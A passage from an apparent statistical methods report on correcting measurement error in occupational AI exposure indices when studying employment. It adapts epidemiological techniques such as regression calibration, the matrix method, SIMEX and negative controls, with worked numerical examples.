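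Statistical methods can help when there are many exposures. Cooper and colleagues mention penalised regression, which shrinks weak or redundant effects towards zero, and Bayesian kernel machine regression, which allows exposures to interact and have nonlinear effects. They also mention quantile g-computation, which estimates the effect of raising all the exposures together by one step, such as from one quarter of the ranking to the next. No method can separate the exposures' effects if the data don't contain enough information to do so, but the combined effect can be much clearer than the individual effects. In Lambert and Schindler's analysis by state, raising AI exposure and remote work together by one standard deviation lowers the junior share of hires by 1.83 points. If AI were the only cause, as in the calculation above, the true figure would be 1.86, so the total hardly depends on which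 explanation is right.

Adjustment can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for, and controlling for an occupation's share of graduates may do this. A control measured before ChatGPT's release is safer, because generative AI had not yet changed it. Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, from 2021–22, mostly predates the release.

Forked Lightning suggests a different connection, that remote work prepared firms for AI by forcing them to turn office routines into shared documents, customer tickets and other digital records. If so, AI might have replaced juniors mainly in occupations that had already gone remote. An accurate measure of AI use could still show this effect with remote work held constant, but a 2023 score that ignores whether firms have such records could not. The regression would then attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

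Controlling for a job's cognitive content poses a similar risk, because that content is much of what exposes the job to LLMs. It is like estimating the harm from silica dust while holding constant how much stone each worker cuts.

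## What corrections are possible when some workers' own exposure has been measured?

When researchers know how some workers actually use AI, they can estimate the error in an index and correct a study's result for it. Epidemiologists do this with a validation study, which measures exposure in the same people by the cheap method used for everyone in the main study and by a more accurate one. For AI, the cheap method is the occupation's score and the more accurate one is usually the worker's own report. These corrections don't remove confounding, and they can magnify it.

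### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces the cheap measure with the exposure it predicts. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a review of radiation and other environmental research, describes three steps. Researchers use the validation sample to predict true exposure from the cheap measure. They then relate the outcome to the predicted exposure, and finally widen the margin of error because the prediction is itself uncertain. In a linear model with a single index, the first two steps amount to a division:

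corrected effect = *b* / *g*

Here *b* is the change in the outcome per unit of the index, and *g* is the change in adoption per unit of the index in the validation sample.

The survey by Bick and colleagues can be used to calculate *g* for Felten's index. The index has a correlation of 0.73 with adoption, and adoption rates have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across occupations, so one standard deviation of the index goes with about 15 points more adoption (0.73 × 21). If a study finds that employment fell by 1% for each standard deviation of the index, dividing 1% by 0.152, the unrounded value of *g*, gives a fall of about 6.6% when an occupation goes from no adoption to full adoption. Few occupations are near either extreme, so it is safer to report a fall of 0.66% for every 10 points of adoption. Hartley and colleagues made the same calculation when they divided the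 fall in job postings by the rise in adoption.

Small survey samples do little harm here. Random error in the adoption rates adds scatter around the line but doesn't bias its slope, whereas the same error would shrink the slope if the rates were used as the exposure. Wrong answers are a bigger problem. If one worker in ten answers incorrectly, the estimated effect is again 25% too large. If raters and workers share an error, as Henseke and colleagues suspect they may, *g* can come out too large and the corrected effect too small.

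### What the correction costs in precision

Horick, Weller and colleagues (2005), in *Home Endotoxin Exposure and Wheeze in Infants*, used regression calibration to study endotoxin, a bacterial substance that inflames the airways when inhaled. They wanted to know the effect of airborne endotoxin, but had measured it in living-room dust in 360 children's homes. They had measured endotoxin in both dust and air in a validation sample of 82 homes. Their published figures imply that homes with ten times as much endotoxin in the dust had only about twice as much in the air.

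Before the correction, a rise in dust endotoxin across the middle half of homes went with 1.33 times the risk of wheezing (95% interval 1.11 to 1.60). After it, the same kind of rise in airborne endotoxin went with 3.11 times the risk (1.04 to 9.28). If Horick and colleagues had known the relationship between dust and air exactly, the corrected interval would have been about 1.5 to 6.5. The rest of its width comes from having estimated *g* in only 82 homes. The variance of a corrected effect includes both sources of uncertainty:

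variance = var(*b*) / *g*² + *b*² × var(*g*) / *g*⁴

In the AI example, suppose the 1% fall has a standard error of 0.3 points and the survey covers 300 equally weighted occupations. The standard error of *g* is then about 0.8 points of adoption, and the standard error of the 6.6% is 2.0 points. Almost all of the uncertainty in the 6.6% comes from the employment study, so a larger survey of adoption would barely reduce it.

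A weak index is much harder to correct. Alpha has a correlation of only 0.21 with adoption, so a one-standard-deviation difference in alpha corresponds to about 4.4 points of adoption, and the 1% fall becomes 23% after correction. Uncertainty about *g* alone gives a range of 15% to 48%. In simulations, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* found the method generally unbiased when the reliability of the error-prone measure was above 0.2, but unstable when the correction factor was close to zero. Alpha, by comparison, explains less than 5% of the variation in adoption. The variance formula is also a poor guide when *g* is uncertain, and *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* uses a formula that allows an asymmetric interval.

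### When the 6.6% is the wrong answer

Horick and colleagues checked four conditions before they applied the correction:

| Condition | Check in the endotoxin study | Prospects for an AI index |
|---|---|---|
| True exposure rises in a straight line with the cheap measure, with even scatter | Curves fitted no better than a line | Easy to check with a survey of adoption |
| The outcome follows a straight line on the model's scale | This failed for extreme homes, so they dropped the top and bottom 5% | Easy to check with employment data |
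| The cheap measure adds nothing once true exposure is known | Adding dust to a model with air made no clear difference, but the test had only 34 children, nine of whom wheezed | Probably fails |
| The error is not severe | Dust and other features of the home had a multiple correlation of 0.67 with air | Depends on the index |

The correction assumes that a high score is related to employment only because it goes with more AI use. Felten's index also picks up other things that affect office workers, and dividing by 0.152 multiplies any resulting bias by 6.6. If half of the 1% fall came from a slump in office hiring, the corrected estimate of the fall due to AI would be 6.6%, when the true figure was 3.3%. Firms that stop hiring before they adopt AI would cause a similar problem, because adoption would not capture their effect.

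Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, show how badly the method can fail. They had waist measurements for 648 Dutch adults and scans of the fat around their organs. Using the scans, they estimated that insulin resistance was 27% higher for each standard deviation of this fat. The uncorrected waist measurements gave 30%. They then calibrated the waist measurements with the scans of 260 randomly chosen people, as if the others had not been scanned. The estimate rose to 67% (interval 24% to 126%), so the correction turned a small bias into a large one. The researchers suspect this happened because waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which is itself associated with insulin resistance.

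The corrected figure also depends on the periods the two studies cover. The 15-point difference in adoption between occupations comes from surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. If the 1% fall in employment had already happened by 2024, when that difference might have been half as large, the corrected figure would be about 13%. The result describes the effect of a whole occupation adopting AI, not of one worker's own use.

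Both regressions also need the same control variables. Suppose that controlling for remote work reduces *b* to 0.4%. Among occupations with equal amounts of remote work, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index might be associated with only a six-percentage-point increase in adoption. The corrected effect is then 0.4% divided by 0.06, or 6.7%. Dividing by the original 0.152 would give 2.6%, which is too small because only one of the regressions would control for remote work.

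Calibration does little for studies that compare fifths of occupations. *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* found that calibrating an exposure before sorting people into groups often brought little improvement. With one index and no other predictors, calibration applies the same linear conversion to every score, so the ranking does not change and the same occupations remain in the top fifth. Researchers can instead divide the difference in outcomes between two groups by the difference in their adoption rates.

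*Who Counts as Exposed* fits ratings to Claude use for a different purpose. The raters' weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of the raters' scores, not an adoption rate.

### The matrix method

Studies that label workers as exposed or unexposed need a different correction. Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013), in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, trace the matrix method to a 1977 paper by Barron. It reverses the formula that predicts how many people a label will call exposed. If *q* is the share of a group with the label, the share who are truly exposed is

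*p* = (*q* − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, the top-fifth label had a sensitivity of 0.31 and a specificity of 0.89. It covered 20% of the people who kept their jobs and 23.4% of those who lost them. The formula corrects these shares to 45% and 62%, which raises the odds ratio from 1.23 to its true value of 2.

This works because the sensitivity and specificity in the example are exact. With a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.89, the corrected odds ratio is about 2.5. At 0.82 it is about 4, and at 0.80 the formula implies that nobody who kept their job uses AI. Nouri and colleagues point out that the method fails if sensitivity and specificity sum to one, and gives negative numbers of people if they sum to less.

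Correcting with accuracy figures from another country could therefore be worse than not correcting at all. In the low-adoption European example, the same kind of label had a sensitivity of 0.53 and a specificity of 0.81. Applying these figures to the American data would change an observed odds ratio of 1.23 to nearly 5.

### The Finnish corrections

Solovieva and colleagues used their estimates of sensitivity and specificity to correct the associations between their Finnish matrix and people's health. Some of the results were as follows, with 95% intervals:

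| Group, exposure and outcome | Odds ratio from the matrix | Published corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high demands, depressive symptoms | 1.15 (0.96–1.37) | 2.08 (1.74–2.48) |
| Men, high job strain, depressive symptoms | 1.34 (1.04–1.72) | 1.70 (1.34–2.15) |
| Men, monotonous work, depressive symptoms | 0.95 (0.75–1.21) | 0.81 (0.67–0.99) |
| Women, low support, depressive symptoms | 0.97 (0.83–1.13) | 0.79 (0.69–0.92) |
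| Women, low support, back pain | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 0.83 (0.74–0.94) |

The correction seems to have worked for men with high demands, since men's own reports gave an odds ratio of 1.98. But the corrected results also suggest that monotonous work protects men from depression and that a lack of support protects women, although women who reported low support had 2.75 times the odds of depressive symptoms. The matrix method moves odds ratios further from 1 in either direction, so a chance dip to 0.97 becomes an apparent benefit. A ratio of 1 should stay at 1, yet one changed from 1.00 to 0.83, possibly because the correction started from figures that weren't adjusted for age and education.

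The corrected intervals are also too narrow. For men with high demands, the upper limit is 1.43 times the lower one both before and after the correction. Applying the formula to each end of the original interval, with the 32% of men whom the matrix labels exposed, gives limits of about 0.8 and 10. The correction leaves an odds ratio of 1 unchanged, so an interval that included 1 before the correction should still include it afterwards. The regained statistical significance that Solovieva and colleagues report for several associations doesn't support their conclusion that the matrix's ability to detect expected effects improved substantially.

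Researchers who know enough about the error can remove the bias, but the corrected estimate will still vary more than one based on true exposure (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010, *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*). Nouri and colleagues illustrate this with a study of antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death, which checked mothers' interview answers against medical records. The correction raised the odds ratio from 1.12 to 1.26 and widened the interval from about 0.83–1.52 to 0.84–1.89.

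They also give a variance formula, originally from Greenland, that adds chance variation in the main study to uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. It then divides the total by the square of (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the top-fifth AI label, that means dividing by about 0.04. Here is the result for a study of 1,000 people who lost their jobs and 1,000 who kept them:

| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
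|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.23 | 0.99–1.52 |
| Corrected, treating the label's accuracy as certain | 2.0 | 0.95–4.2 |
| Corrected, with accuracy estimated from 1,000 workers | 2.0 | 0.93–4.3 |
| Corrected, with accuracy estimated from 100 workers | 2.0 | 0.77–5.2 |

Most of the extra width comes from the poor label, so even a perfect validation study could not make this estimate precise.

A related approach, the inverse matrix method, uses the share of workers with each label who are truly exposed. In simulations by Nouri and colleagues, it was always more efficient than the matrix method. For AI, these shares are the adoption rates in the two groups of occupations. They depend on the outcome even when the label's errors don't. In the example, 70% of people in the top fifth who kept their jobs use AI, compared with 82% of those who lost them. A general survey of workers gives only an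 average, so the method also needs adoption rates for people who lost their jobs.

Exposure data often come from different methods in different years. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* accounts for this with a Bayesian hierarchical model that estimates the unknown true exposures together with the health effect. In simulations, the model corrected the bias from very complex errors. Rehms and colleagues also applied it to radon and lung cancer in German uranium miners. A similar model for AI exposure could use index scores for 2023, when few surveys existed, and adoption rates for later years. The interval around the estimated effect would then reflect the weaker evidence for 2023.

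### Combining individual and group measurements

A worker's own report is noisy, and an occupation's average misses differences among its workers. *Maximizing accuracy and precision using individual and grouped exposure assessments* (1996) tested a compromise in simulated studies of 100 people in four exposure groups. Individual averages again shrank the estimated slope, and group averages again made it less precise. A hybrid based on the James–Stein estimator, which pulls each person's average towards the group's, controlled both problems.

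The hybrid gives a worker the exposure

*Z* + *w*(*X* − *Z*)

where *Z* is the group's average and *X* is the average of her own measurements. The weight *w* is the variance between workers in the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of a worker's average from week to week. Suppose payroll clerks average five hours of AI use a week, and one clerk reports nine. If clerks' usual hours have a variance of 16 and one clerk's weekly hours also have a variance of 16, *w* is 0.5 and her estimate is seven hours. If she reports an average of nine over four weeks, *w* rises to 0.8 and her estimate is 8.2.

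The hybrid turns classical error into Berkson error. Clerks who report nine hours in one week truly average seven, so assigning them seven leaves a linear slope unbiased. This assumes that an extra hour has the same effect whether the difference is between two clerks or between two occupations. If colleagues' use also matters, the hybrid mixes its effect with that of the worker's own use, and the researcher needs the between-and-within model instead.

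Heederik and Attfield (2000), in *Characterization of Dust Exposure for the Study of Chronic Occupational Lung Disease*, tested pooling on 36,824 dust samples from 1,172 American coal miners. They related average exposure to the loss of lung function over 11 years. With only three samples per miner, the slope was −1.8, about a third of its size when they used every sample. When they averaged the same three samples per miner by mine and by six job categories, the slope became −5.6, close to the result with 11 times as much data. However, its standard error was 2.2, compared with 1.1 for the individual averages.

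Most of the other groupings gave smaller slopes, and many of these were not statistically significant. The best one grouped workers by both job and mine. The equivalent for AI would be a matrix by occupation and employer, which requires several workers from each employer.

Researchers can also adjust group values for individuals by hand. *A hybrid expert approach for retrospective assessment of occupational exposures* describes a Montreal study of prostate cancer in which experts started with a profile of typical exposures for each job, based on earlier evaluations. They then reviewed each of the 16,065 jobs that 4,005 men had held. An AI study could start with the score for payroll clerks and let coders adjust it for a clerk who says her firm bans chatbots. Coders would have to make these adjustments without knowing who later lost their jobs.

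### Choosing whom to measure

In a two-phase study, researchers take a cheap measurement of everyone, then use it to choose the people whose exposure they will measure properly. In simulations, Nab and colleagues compared choosing these people at random, choosing equal numbers from ten bands of the cheap measurement, and choosing only those with the highest and lowest values. When the validation sample was 10% of the study, choosing equal numbers from each band improved efficiency by 31% over random choice, and choosing the extremes improved it by 36%. When the sample was 40% of the study, the gains were only 10% and 12%.

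These gains came with more bias and less trustworthy intervals, and they required non-differential error. That condition probably failed in the data on Dutch adults. There, an analysis of only the validated people gave 26% when they were chosen at random, close to the true 27%, but 20% when they were chosen by bands and 18% when they were chosen by extremes.

When choosing whose AI exposure to measure, sampling workers from every score band is better than sampling only the highest- and lowest-scoring occupations, such as software developers and roofers. Sampling only the extremes would give a precise straight-line estimate of the relationship between the score and measured exposure, but it could not show whether that relationship curves in between, and it would miss many occupations where the score is wrong.

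Researchers can also choose whom to measure by outcome. Suppose 500 of 50,000 workers lose their jobs. A random validation sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, too few to show whether the index is wrong about their exposure more often than about other workers'. Measuring all 500, plus 500 of the other 49,500, solves this problem as long as each person in the second group counts 99 times in the analysis. Gustafson and McCandless compare such weighting to making extra copies of people who were unlikely to enter the sample.

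But people who have just lost their jobs may remember their AI use differently. To avoid this problem, employers could store everyone's software logs before any layoffs, and researchers could then analyse only the logs of the workers they select.

### A validation study for AI

An ideal validation study would link workers' AI use to later records of their pay and employment. Researchers can estimate *g* from the Real-Time Population Survey, but it covers different people from those in payroll records, so they can't use it to test whether a score affects outcomes only through adoption. The Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard links AI use to such records, but its 11 occupations are too alike in exposure to show how adoption changes with the score.

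Yin and Ogut note that the effective sample size in studies of exposure depends on the number of occupations, and the same is largely true of a validation study. The next table compares three ways to allocate 6,000 interviews, using the American figures for variation in adoption within and between occupations. It gives the standard error of *g* in points of adoption per standard deviation of Felten's index. The last column shows the share of a true slope that would remain if researchers used the survey's adoption rates directly as the exposure.

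| Occupations | Workers in each | Standard error of *g* | Share of the slope that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 150 | 40 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.96 |

Of these designs, 300 occupations with 20 workers each is the best for calibrating an index. A matrix of adoption rates needs more workers per occupation. A reasonable compromise would be to survey 20 workers in most occupations and 100 in a few where scores and reported use disagree most, such as receptionists, medical secretaries and customer service representatives. Separate values for young and older workers would require 100 workers in each age group.

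The workers in each occupation should come from many employers, with at least two from the same employer where possible. Otherwise researchers can't tell a difference between firms from a difference between people. The interviews would need to cover the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Use of AI at work, with named products and AI inside ordinary office software | Workers may not recognise embedded AI |
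| Hours of use last week, and again some weeks later for a quarter of the sample | Separates habits from one unusual week |
| Tasks in the job, and which of them involve AI | Shows whether the index fails on the tasks or on the people |
| Date of first use | Gives the matrix a time axis |
| Job title in the worker's own words | Lets researchers check the occupation code |
| Employer's licences, bans and automated systems | Captures AI that affects workers who never touch it |

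Yin and Ogut argue that fully correcting scores from chat logs requires data on the same list of tasks for both users and non-users of the platform. Interviewers should therefore ask about tasks before they ask about AI, so that people who don't use AI complete the whole list.

Self-reports are still imperfect. Diet researchers also rely on people's own accounts, and they check some of these against a better measure. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers research on diet, stresses that such calibration studies must be large enough and representative of the main study. In an AI study, researchers could compare a few hundred volunteers' answers with software logs. If the logs showed that 10% of receptionists who reported no use had AI in their booking system, researchers could adjust the adoption rate before calculating *g*.

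A sample of workers can't include people who were never hired, so the study would also have to ask employers how many junior posts they had planned in each occupation, how many they filled, and whether AI was a reason for leaving the others empty.

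## What can be done when no worker's own exposure has been measured?

Until a validation study measures workers' own exposure, researchers can state how wrong they think an AI exposure index is and calculate how that error would affect their results. They can also test the index on outcomes that AI could not have affected.

### Quantitative bias analysis

A quantitative bias analysis replaces unknown error rates with plausible ranges. Cooper and colleagues describe two versions. A multidimensional analysis gives a corrected effect for each combination of assumed sensitivity and specificity. A probabilistic analysis draws the error rates at random from stated distributions, usually thousands of times, and reports the spread of the corrected effects.

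The earlier comparison of the top fifth of occupations with the rest, in which a true odds ratio of 2 appeared as 1.23, shows how this works. The researcher first has to define exposure, for instance as a worker's own use of AI. She then needs plausible values for sensitivity and specificity. These are hard to guess directly, but she can calculate both from the adoption rates in the two groups, which are easier to guess. For example, adoption of 70% in the top fifth and 40% elsewhere implies a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.89.

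Let *a* be the adoption rate in the top fifth and *b* the rate elsewhere, both among people who kept their jobs. If using AI multiplies a worker's odds of job loss by *OR*, it multiplies the overall odds in the top fifth by 1 + *a*(*OR* − 1), and those in the rest by 1 + *b*(*OR* − 1). The observed odds ratio, *O*, is the first of these divided by the second. Solving for *OR* gives

corrected odds ratio = 1 + (*O* − 1) / (*a* − *O* × *b*)

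With *O* = 1.23, the corrected odds ratios are:

| Adoption in the top fifth | 30% adoption elsewhere | 40% elsewhere | 50% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.1 | impossible |
| 70% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The observed odds ratio can't exceed *a*/*b*, however harmful AI is, which makes one combination impossible. With rates of 60% and 50%, the limit is 1.2, so an observed odds ratio of 1.23 would have to come partly from chance or another bias.

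In a probabilistic analysis, the researcher might treat every adoption rate from 60% to 80% as equally likely in the top fifth, and every rate from 30% to 45% as equally likely elsewhere. The median corrected odds ratio is then about 2.0, and 95% of the values lie between 1.6 and 3.6. This range reflects only her uncertainty about adoption. If the study covers 1,000 people who lost their jobs and 1,000 who kept them, accounting for chance as well widens the range to roughly 1 to 8, even after she discards the few impossible draws.

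She should also consider that the label's error may depend on the outcome. If the label's sensitivity were 0.33 among people who lost their jobs and 0.31 among the others, the corrected odds ratio would be 1.6 instead of 2.0. Confounding matters at least as much. If a slump in office hiring alone would have produced an odds ratio of 1.10, the odds ratio attributable to AI is only 1.23/1.10, or about 1.12, and the corrected figure falls to 1.4.

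Cooper and colleagues note that the usual correction formulas don't adjust for confounders, so researchers have to add this step. They also found that bias analysis is rare in environmental and occupational health. In two reviews of studies that had used it, only 25 of 258 studies and 3 of 91 concerned these fields.

### Electric shocks, magnetic fields and a nerve disease

People in electrical occupations have a higher risk of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The association with measured magnetic fields is weaker, so some researchers suspect electric shocks instead. Shocks and magnetic fields are highly correlated, as AI exposure and remote work are. *Job Exposure Matrix for Electric Shock Risks with Their Uncertainties* describes a matrix built to help separate them. Its builders expected misclassification to be a significant source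 of bias and considered bias analysis essential for decisions based on the matrix.

Greenland, Fischer and Kheifets (2016), in *Methods to Explore Uncertainty and Bias Introduced by Job Exposure Matrices*, carried out bias analyses for a study of shocks, magnetic fields and ALS. They list the uncertainties that researchers ignore when giving each worker a fixed value from a matrix. Conditions and working practices differ between people in the same job, and the assessors who fill in the cells may have imprecise or incomplete information. The job may also involve other harmful exposures that the matrix leaves out, which would confound the result.

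Three problems affect the payroll clerks' score of 0.6. Clerks use AI to different degrees, raters disagree about their tasks, and the index leaves out remote work. A bias analysis can use a separate range of values for each. It can also vary the half weight in beta, which *Who Counts as Exposed* describes as a choice "no data can settle".

Researchers can also repeat a study with other matrices. Fischer, Kheifets and colleagues (2015), in *Occupational Exposure to Electric Shocks and Magnetic Fields and Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, used five matrices in Sweden and got similar results with each. Such agreement among AI indices would be less reassuring, because they probably share mistakes.

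### Adding error on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what a study would have found without random error in the exposure. The researcher adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the exposure, records how far the estimated effect shrinks, and extends the trend back to the point of no error.

In the earlier example, each hour of AI use added 10 cents to hourly pay, true hours had a variance of 16 and reporting errors had a variance of 4. The estimate was therefore 8 cents. SIMEX would proceed as follows:

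| Total error variance | Estimated effect per hour |
|---|---|
| 4 (the original data) | 8.0 cents |
| 8 (noise added) | 6.7 cents |
| 12 (more noise added) | 5.7 cents |
| 0 (extrapolated with a parabola) | 9.7 cents |

The extrapolated figure is slightly below the true 10 cents because the real trend isn't a parabola. The gap grows as the reporting errors get larger. With an error variance of 16, the original estimate would be 5 cents and the parabola would give only 7.5 cents.

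Cooper and colleagues mention a London air pollution study that used both SIMEX and regression calibration, and both gave higher risk estimates than the uncorrected analysis. The error in that study could be estimated from separate research in which people carried personal monitors. Without such data, a researcher has to assume the error variance, and the corrected estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

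Disagreement between raters can understate the noise in an exposure score because it leaves out any error the raters share. In the nine-model British index, the disagreement among models implies that noise is only about 4% of the variation. Correcting for that would raise a slope by about 4%, which could be far too little. Treating all of a score's mismatch with adoption as random error could correct too much, because some of the mismatch may be Berkson error.

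For an occupation score, the researcher should draw one noise value per occupation, because all workers in an occupation, such as payroll clerks, share the same error. Drawing a new value for each worker would make the results look more stable than they are.

### Allowing for the spread within an occupation

Berkson error needs a correction when the model is curved, as in logistic regression. The usual analysis puts an occupation's average exposure into the model and reads off a risk. Oraby and colleagues instead calculate the risk at every level of exposure that workers in the job might have, and average those risks:

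risk in the occupation = average over *x* of 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*₀ − *β*₁*x*))

Here *x* is one worker's exposure, *β*₀ sets the risk of someone with no exposure and *β*₁ is the effect to be estimated. The method finds the values of *β*₀ and *β*₁ that best fit the outcomes. It requires an assumption about the shape of the exposure distribution, and the average and standard deviation of exposure in each job, which the study took from its magnetic-field matrix. In simulations with true odds ratios between 1 and 1.5, the remaining bias was negligible, except in the analyses of similar people, where every method failed.

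They also derived a version for Poisson regression, which models counts such as the number of layoffs in a year, but did not simulate it because they expected the results to match those for logistic regression. That is doubtful, since Berkson error can bias a Poisson estimate in the opposite direction from a logistic one. Suppose payroll clerks' weekly hours of AI use follow a gamma distribution with a mean and standard deviation of five, and each hour multiplies the layoff rate by 1.105. The average rate among the clerks is then twice that of non-users, although a clerk who used AI for exactly five hours would have a rate only 1.65 times as high. A researcher who assigned every clerk five hours would conclude that each hour multiplies the rate by 1.15 instead of 1.105.

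The Poisson formula also fails for strong effects. With these figures, it gives an infinite average rate if each hour multiplies the rate by 1.22 or more, because a gamma distribution includes a few people with impossibly long hours.

AI exposure indices don't show how exposure varies within an occupation, so a researcher studying hours of use would have to assume how those hours are distributed among its workers. If the measure is only whether a worker uses AI, the adoption rate is enough. If 20% of an occupation's workers use AI, its risk is 0.8 times the risk of non-users plus 0.2 times the risk of users. In the earlier example of job loss, fitting this equation gives the correct odds ratio of 6.3 whichever occupations the researcher compares, whereas ordinary logistic regression gave odds ratios from 3.4 to 23.4, depending on the occupations.

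### Shared and individual error in one model

The Berkson adjustment assumes that each occupation's average is correct, but a Bayesian hierarchical model can also allow for errors in the averages. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* joins three models. One relates the outcome to true exposure, another relates recorded exposure to true exposure, and the third describes which true exposures are plausible. A computer then tries many combinations of values for the unknowns and keeps them in proportion to how well they fit the data and the starting assumptions.

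The study's German uranium miners show why the errors need separate treatment. For many years, a miner's recorded exposure was the estimated radon concentration for a hewer, who cut the ore, multiplied by correction factors for the miner's activity, his working hours and the state of the radon gas. Experts often used one factor for several years or mines, so a mistake in it affected everyone it covered. The model treats that mistake as shared classical error and adds Berkson error for how particular mines, years and activities differed from the common value.

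Rehms and colleagues applied the model to 34,809 miners. In a Cox-type model, the correction raised the estimated effect of radon on lung cancer deaths from 0.118 to 0.155 on a logarithmic scale. The 95% interval widened from 0.109–0.128 to 0.107–0.203, about five times its original width. The uncorrected interval was narrow only because that analysis assumed the reconstructed exposures were exact.

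In simulated cohorts of 5,000 miners, where the true effect was known, ignoring the error made the estimates 27% too small for a weaker effect and 34% too small for a stronger one. With the correction, they were 1% and 4% too large. Assuming the wrong shape for some distributions made little difference. The simulations did not test what happens if the analyst misjudges how large the errors are, which is the more likely mistake with AI.

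An AI version might represent a payroll clerk's exposure as

score = true average for payroll clerks + error common to all raters + error of this rater

clerk's own exposure = true average for payroll clerks + her own departure from it

Ratings from several models would help to estimate the error specific to each model, but not the error they all share. A researcher who assumes that the shared error could be as large as 0.2 in either direction can't check that assumption without a better measure of exposure. The statistical model would still be useful because its interval would show how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

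### One index as an instrument for another

If two indices measure the same exposure and their errors are unrelated, an economist can use the second as an instrument for the first. She divides the covariance of the outcome and the second index by the covariance of the two indices. The errors drop out of both covariances, and if the indices are on the same scale, the ratio is the true effect.

For example, suppose each index has a variance of 16, of which 12 reflects true exposure and 4 is the index's own error. An ordinary regression on either index gives 12/16, or 75%, of the true slope. Using one index as an instrument for the other gives the full slope (12/12). But if 4 of the 12 is error shared by both indices, true exposure has a variance of only 8. The ordinary regression then gives 8/16, or 50%, of the true slope, and the instrument gives 8/12, or 67%.

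The result is worse if the shared mistake is related to the outcome. If both indices overrate the exposure of office work, and offices are shedding jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, the regression will show an effect of AI even when there is none, and using the instrument will make that estimate a third larger.

AI exposure indices are likely to share errors, because most draw on O\*NET, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* warns, and LLM raters were trained on much the same text.

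### Bounds from several curved measures

Two indices can also differ because one rater uses the top of the scale more freely than another. A rater might barely distinguish moderately exposed jobs from highly exposed ones, so that its scores rise steeply at first and then flatten. Ogut and Yin allow each index to be a different curve of one hidden exposure. They divide the indices into two sets, average each set to get *A* and *B*, and calculate

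size of the effect = √[cov(*Y*, *A*) × cov(*Y*, *B*) / cov(*A*, *B*)]

The sign comes from the covariance of the outcome, *Y*, with the indices. If *B*'s scale is twice as long as *A*'s, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the difference in scale cancels. With an ordinary instrumental-variable estimate, the answer would depend on which index was used as the instrument.

Curvature doesn't cancel completely, so the method gives a range instead of a single number. The range extends on either side of the estimate by the fraction

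Δ = *C*² × (*κ*₄ − 1 − *κ*₃²) / 8

*C* is the largest curvature of any index relative to its slope, *κ*₃ describes how lopsided the hidden exposure is, and *κ*₄ describes how spread out it is. Estimating *C* takes at least four indices. The researcher regresses each index on the average of some of the others and the square of that average, using the remaining indices as instruments.

Ogut and Yin applied this to six indices and 8.88 million census records from 2015 to 2024. The table gives the change in employment after 2022, apparently in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure:

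| Exposure measure | Estimated change in employment |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5's ratings, the largest fall | −0.262 |
| Smallest fall among the other LLM ratings and Felten's index | −0.197 |
| Webb's patent index | +0.023 |
| Five indices combined, without Webb's | −0.239 |

With *C* = 0.415, *κ*₃ = 0.133 and *κ*₄ = 1.591, Δ is 1.23%. The bounds are therefore about 0.003 on either side of −0.239, compared with a standard error of 0.090. The full 95% interval runs from −0.419 to −0.064.

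The 1.23% measures how much the five indices differ in shape, not the total error in AI exposure. If every rater's scores flattened in the same way, the method would find no curvature, as the researchers' simulations confirm. They also checked that the LLM ratings' errors were nearly uncorrelated after they removed the component common to the ratings. That check can't reveal a mistake that all the raters make, because the mistake becomes part of the common component.

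Webb's index was left out because it shares almost nothing with the other five. This rule was applied before looking at employment, which protects against choosing indices for their results. However, four of the six indices apply the same rubric to the same O\*NET tasks, so they were bound to dominate whatever the six have in common. Webb's low overlap therefore shows that it measures something different, but not that the others measure AI exposure correctly.

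Ogut and Yin also reproduced most of the combined score without any LLM ratings, using a formula based on 83 O\*NET characteristics, such as working with computers and static strength. The formula's rank correlation with the combined score was 0.96. Much of the consensus is therefore a contrast between desk work and manual work. They describe their exercise as reconciling measurements, not estimating jobs lost to AI.

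The bounds that Yin and Ogut calculated by reweighting chat logs address who uses a platform, so they don't cover these shared errors either.

### Outcomes that AI should not affect

If an index predicts something that AI can't have caused, it reflects some other influence. Epidemiologists call a test for this a negative control. Employment before ChatGPT's release is an obvious control for studies of generative AI. In the census records, Ogut and Yin's yearly estimates averaged −0.35 before 2020, then jumped to 0.94 in 2020 and 0.56 in 2021, when remote work helped office jobs. The 2020 jump is more than five times as large as the later effect of −0.239. Without 2020 and 2021, the estimate was 0.042 (standard error 0.114), which is indistinguishable from zero.

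A researcher might also test whether exposure predicts shorter commutes after 2022. Remote work shortens commutes but AI is unlikely to, so a strong association would suggest that the index was capturing remote work. It would not show how much of the fall in employment is due to remote work, because remote work may affect commuting and hiring differently.

Cooper and colleagues cite IARC's advice to check for recall bias with negative control exposures. A survey about AI and job insecurity could list an invented software product alongside ChatGPT. If workers worried about their jobs reported using the invented product more often than other workers did, their reports of using AI would be suspect too. In a similar test, Henseke and colleagues found that their index did not predict the use of automated machinery.

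### Effects that the index should find

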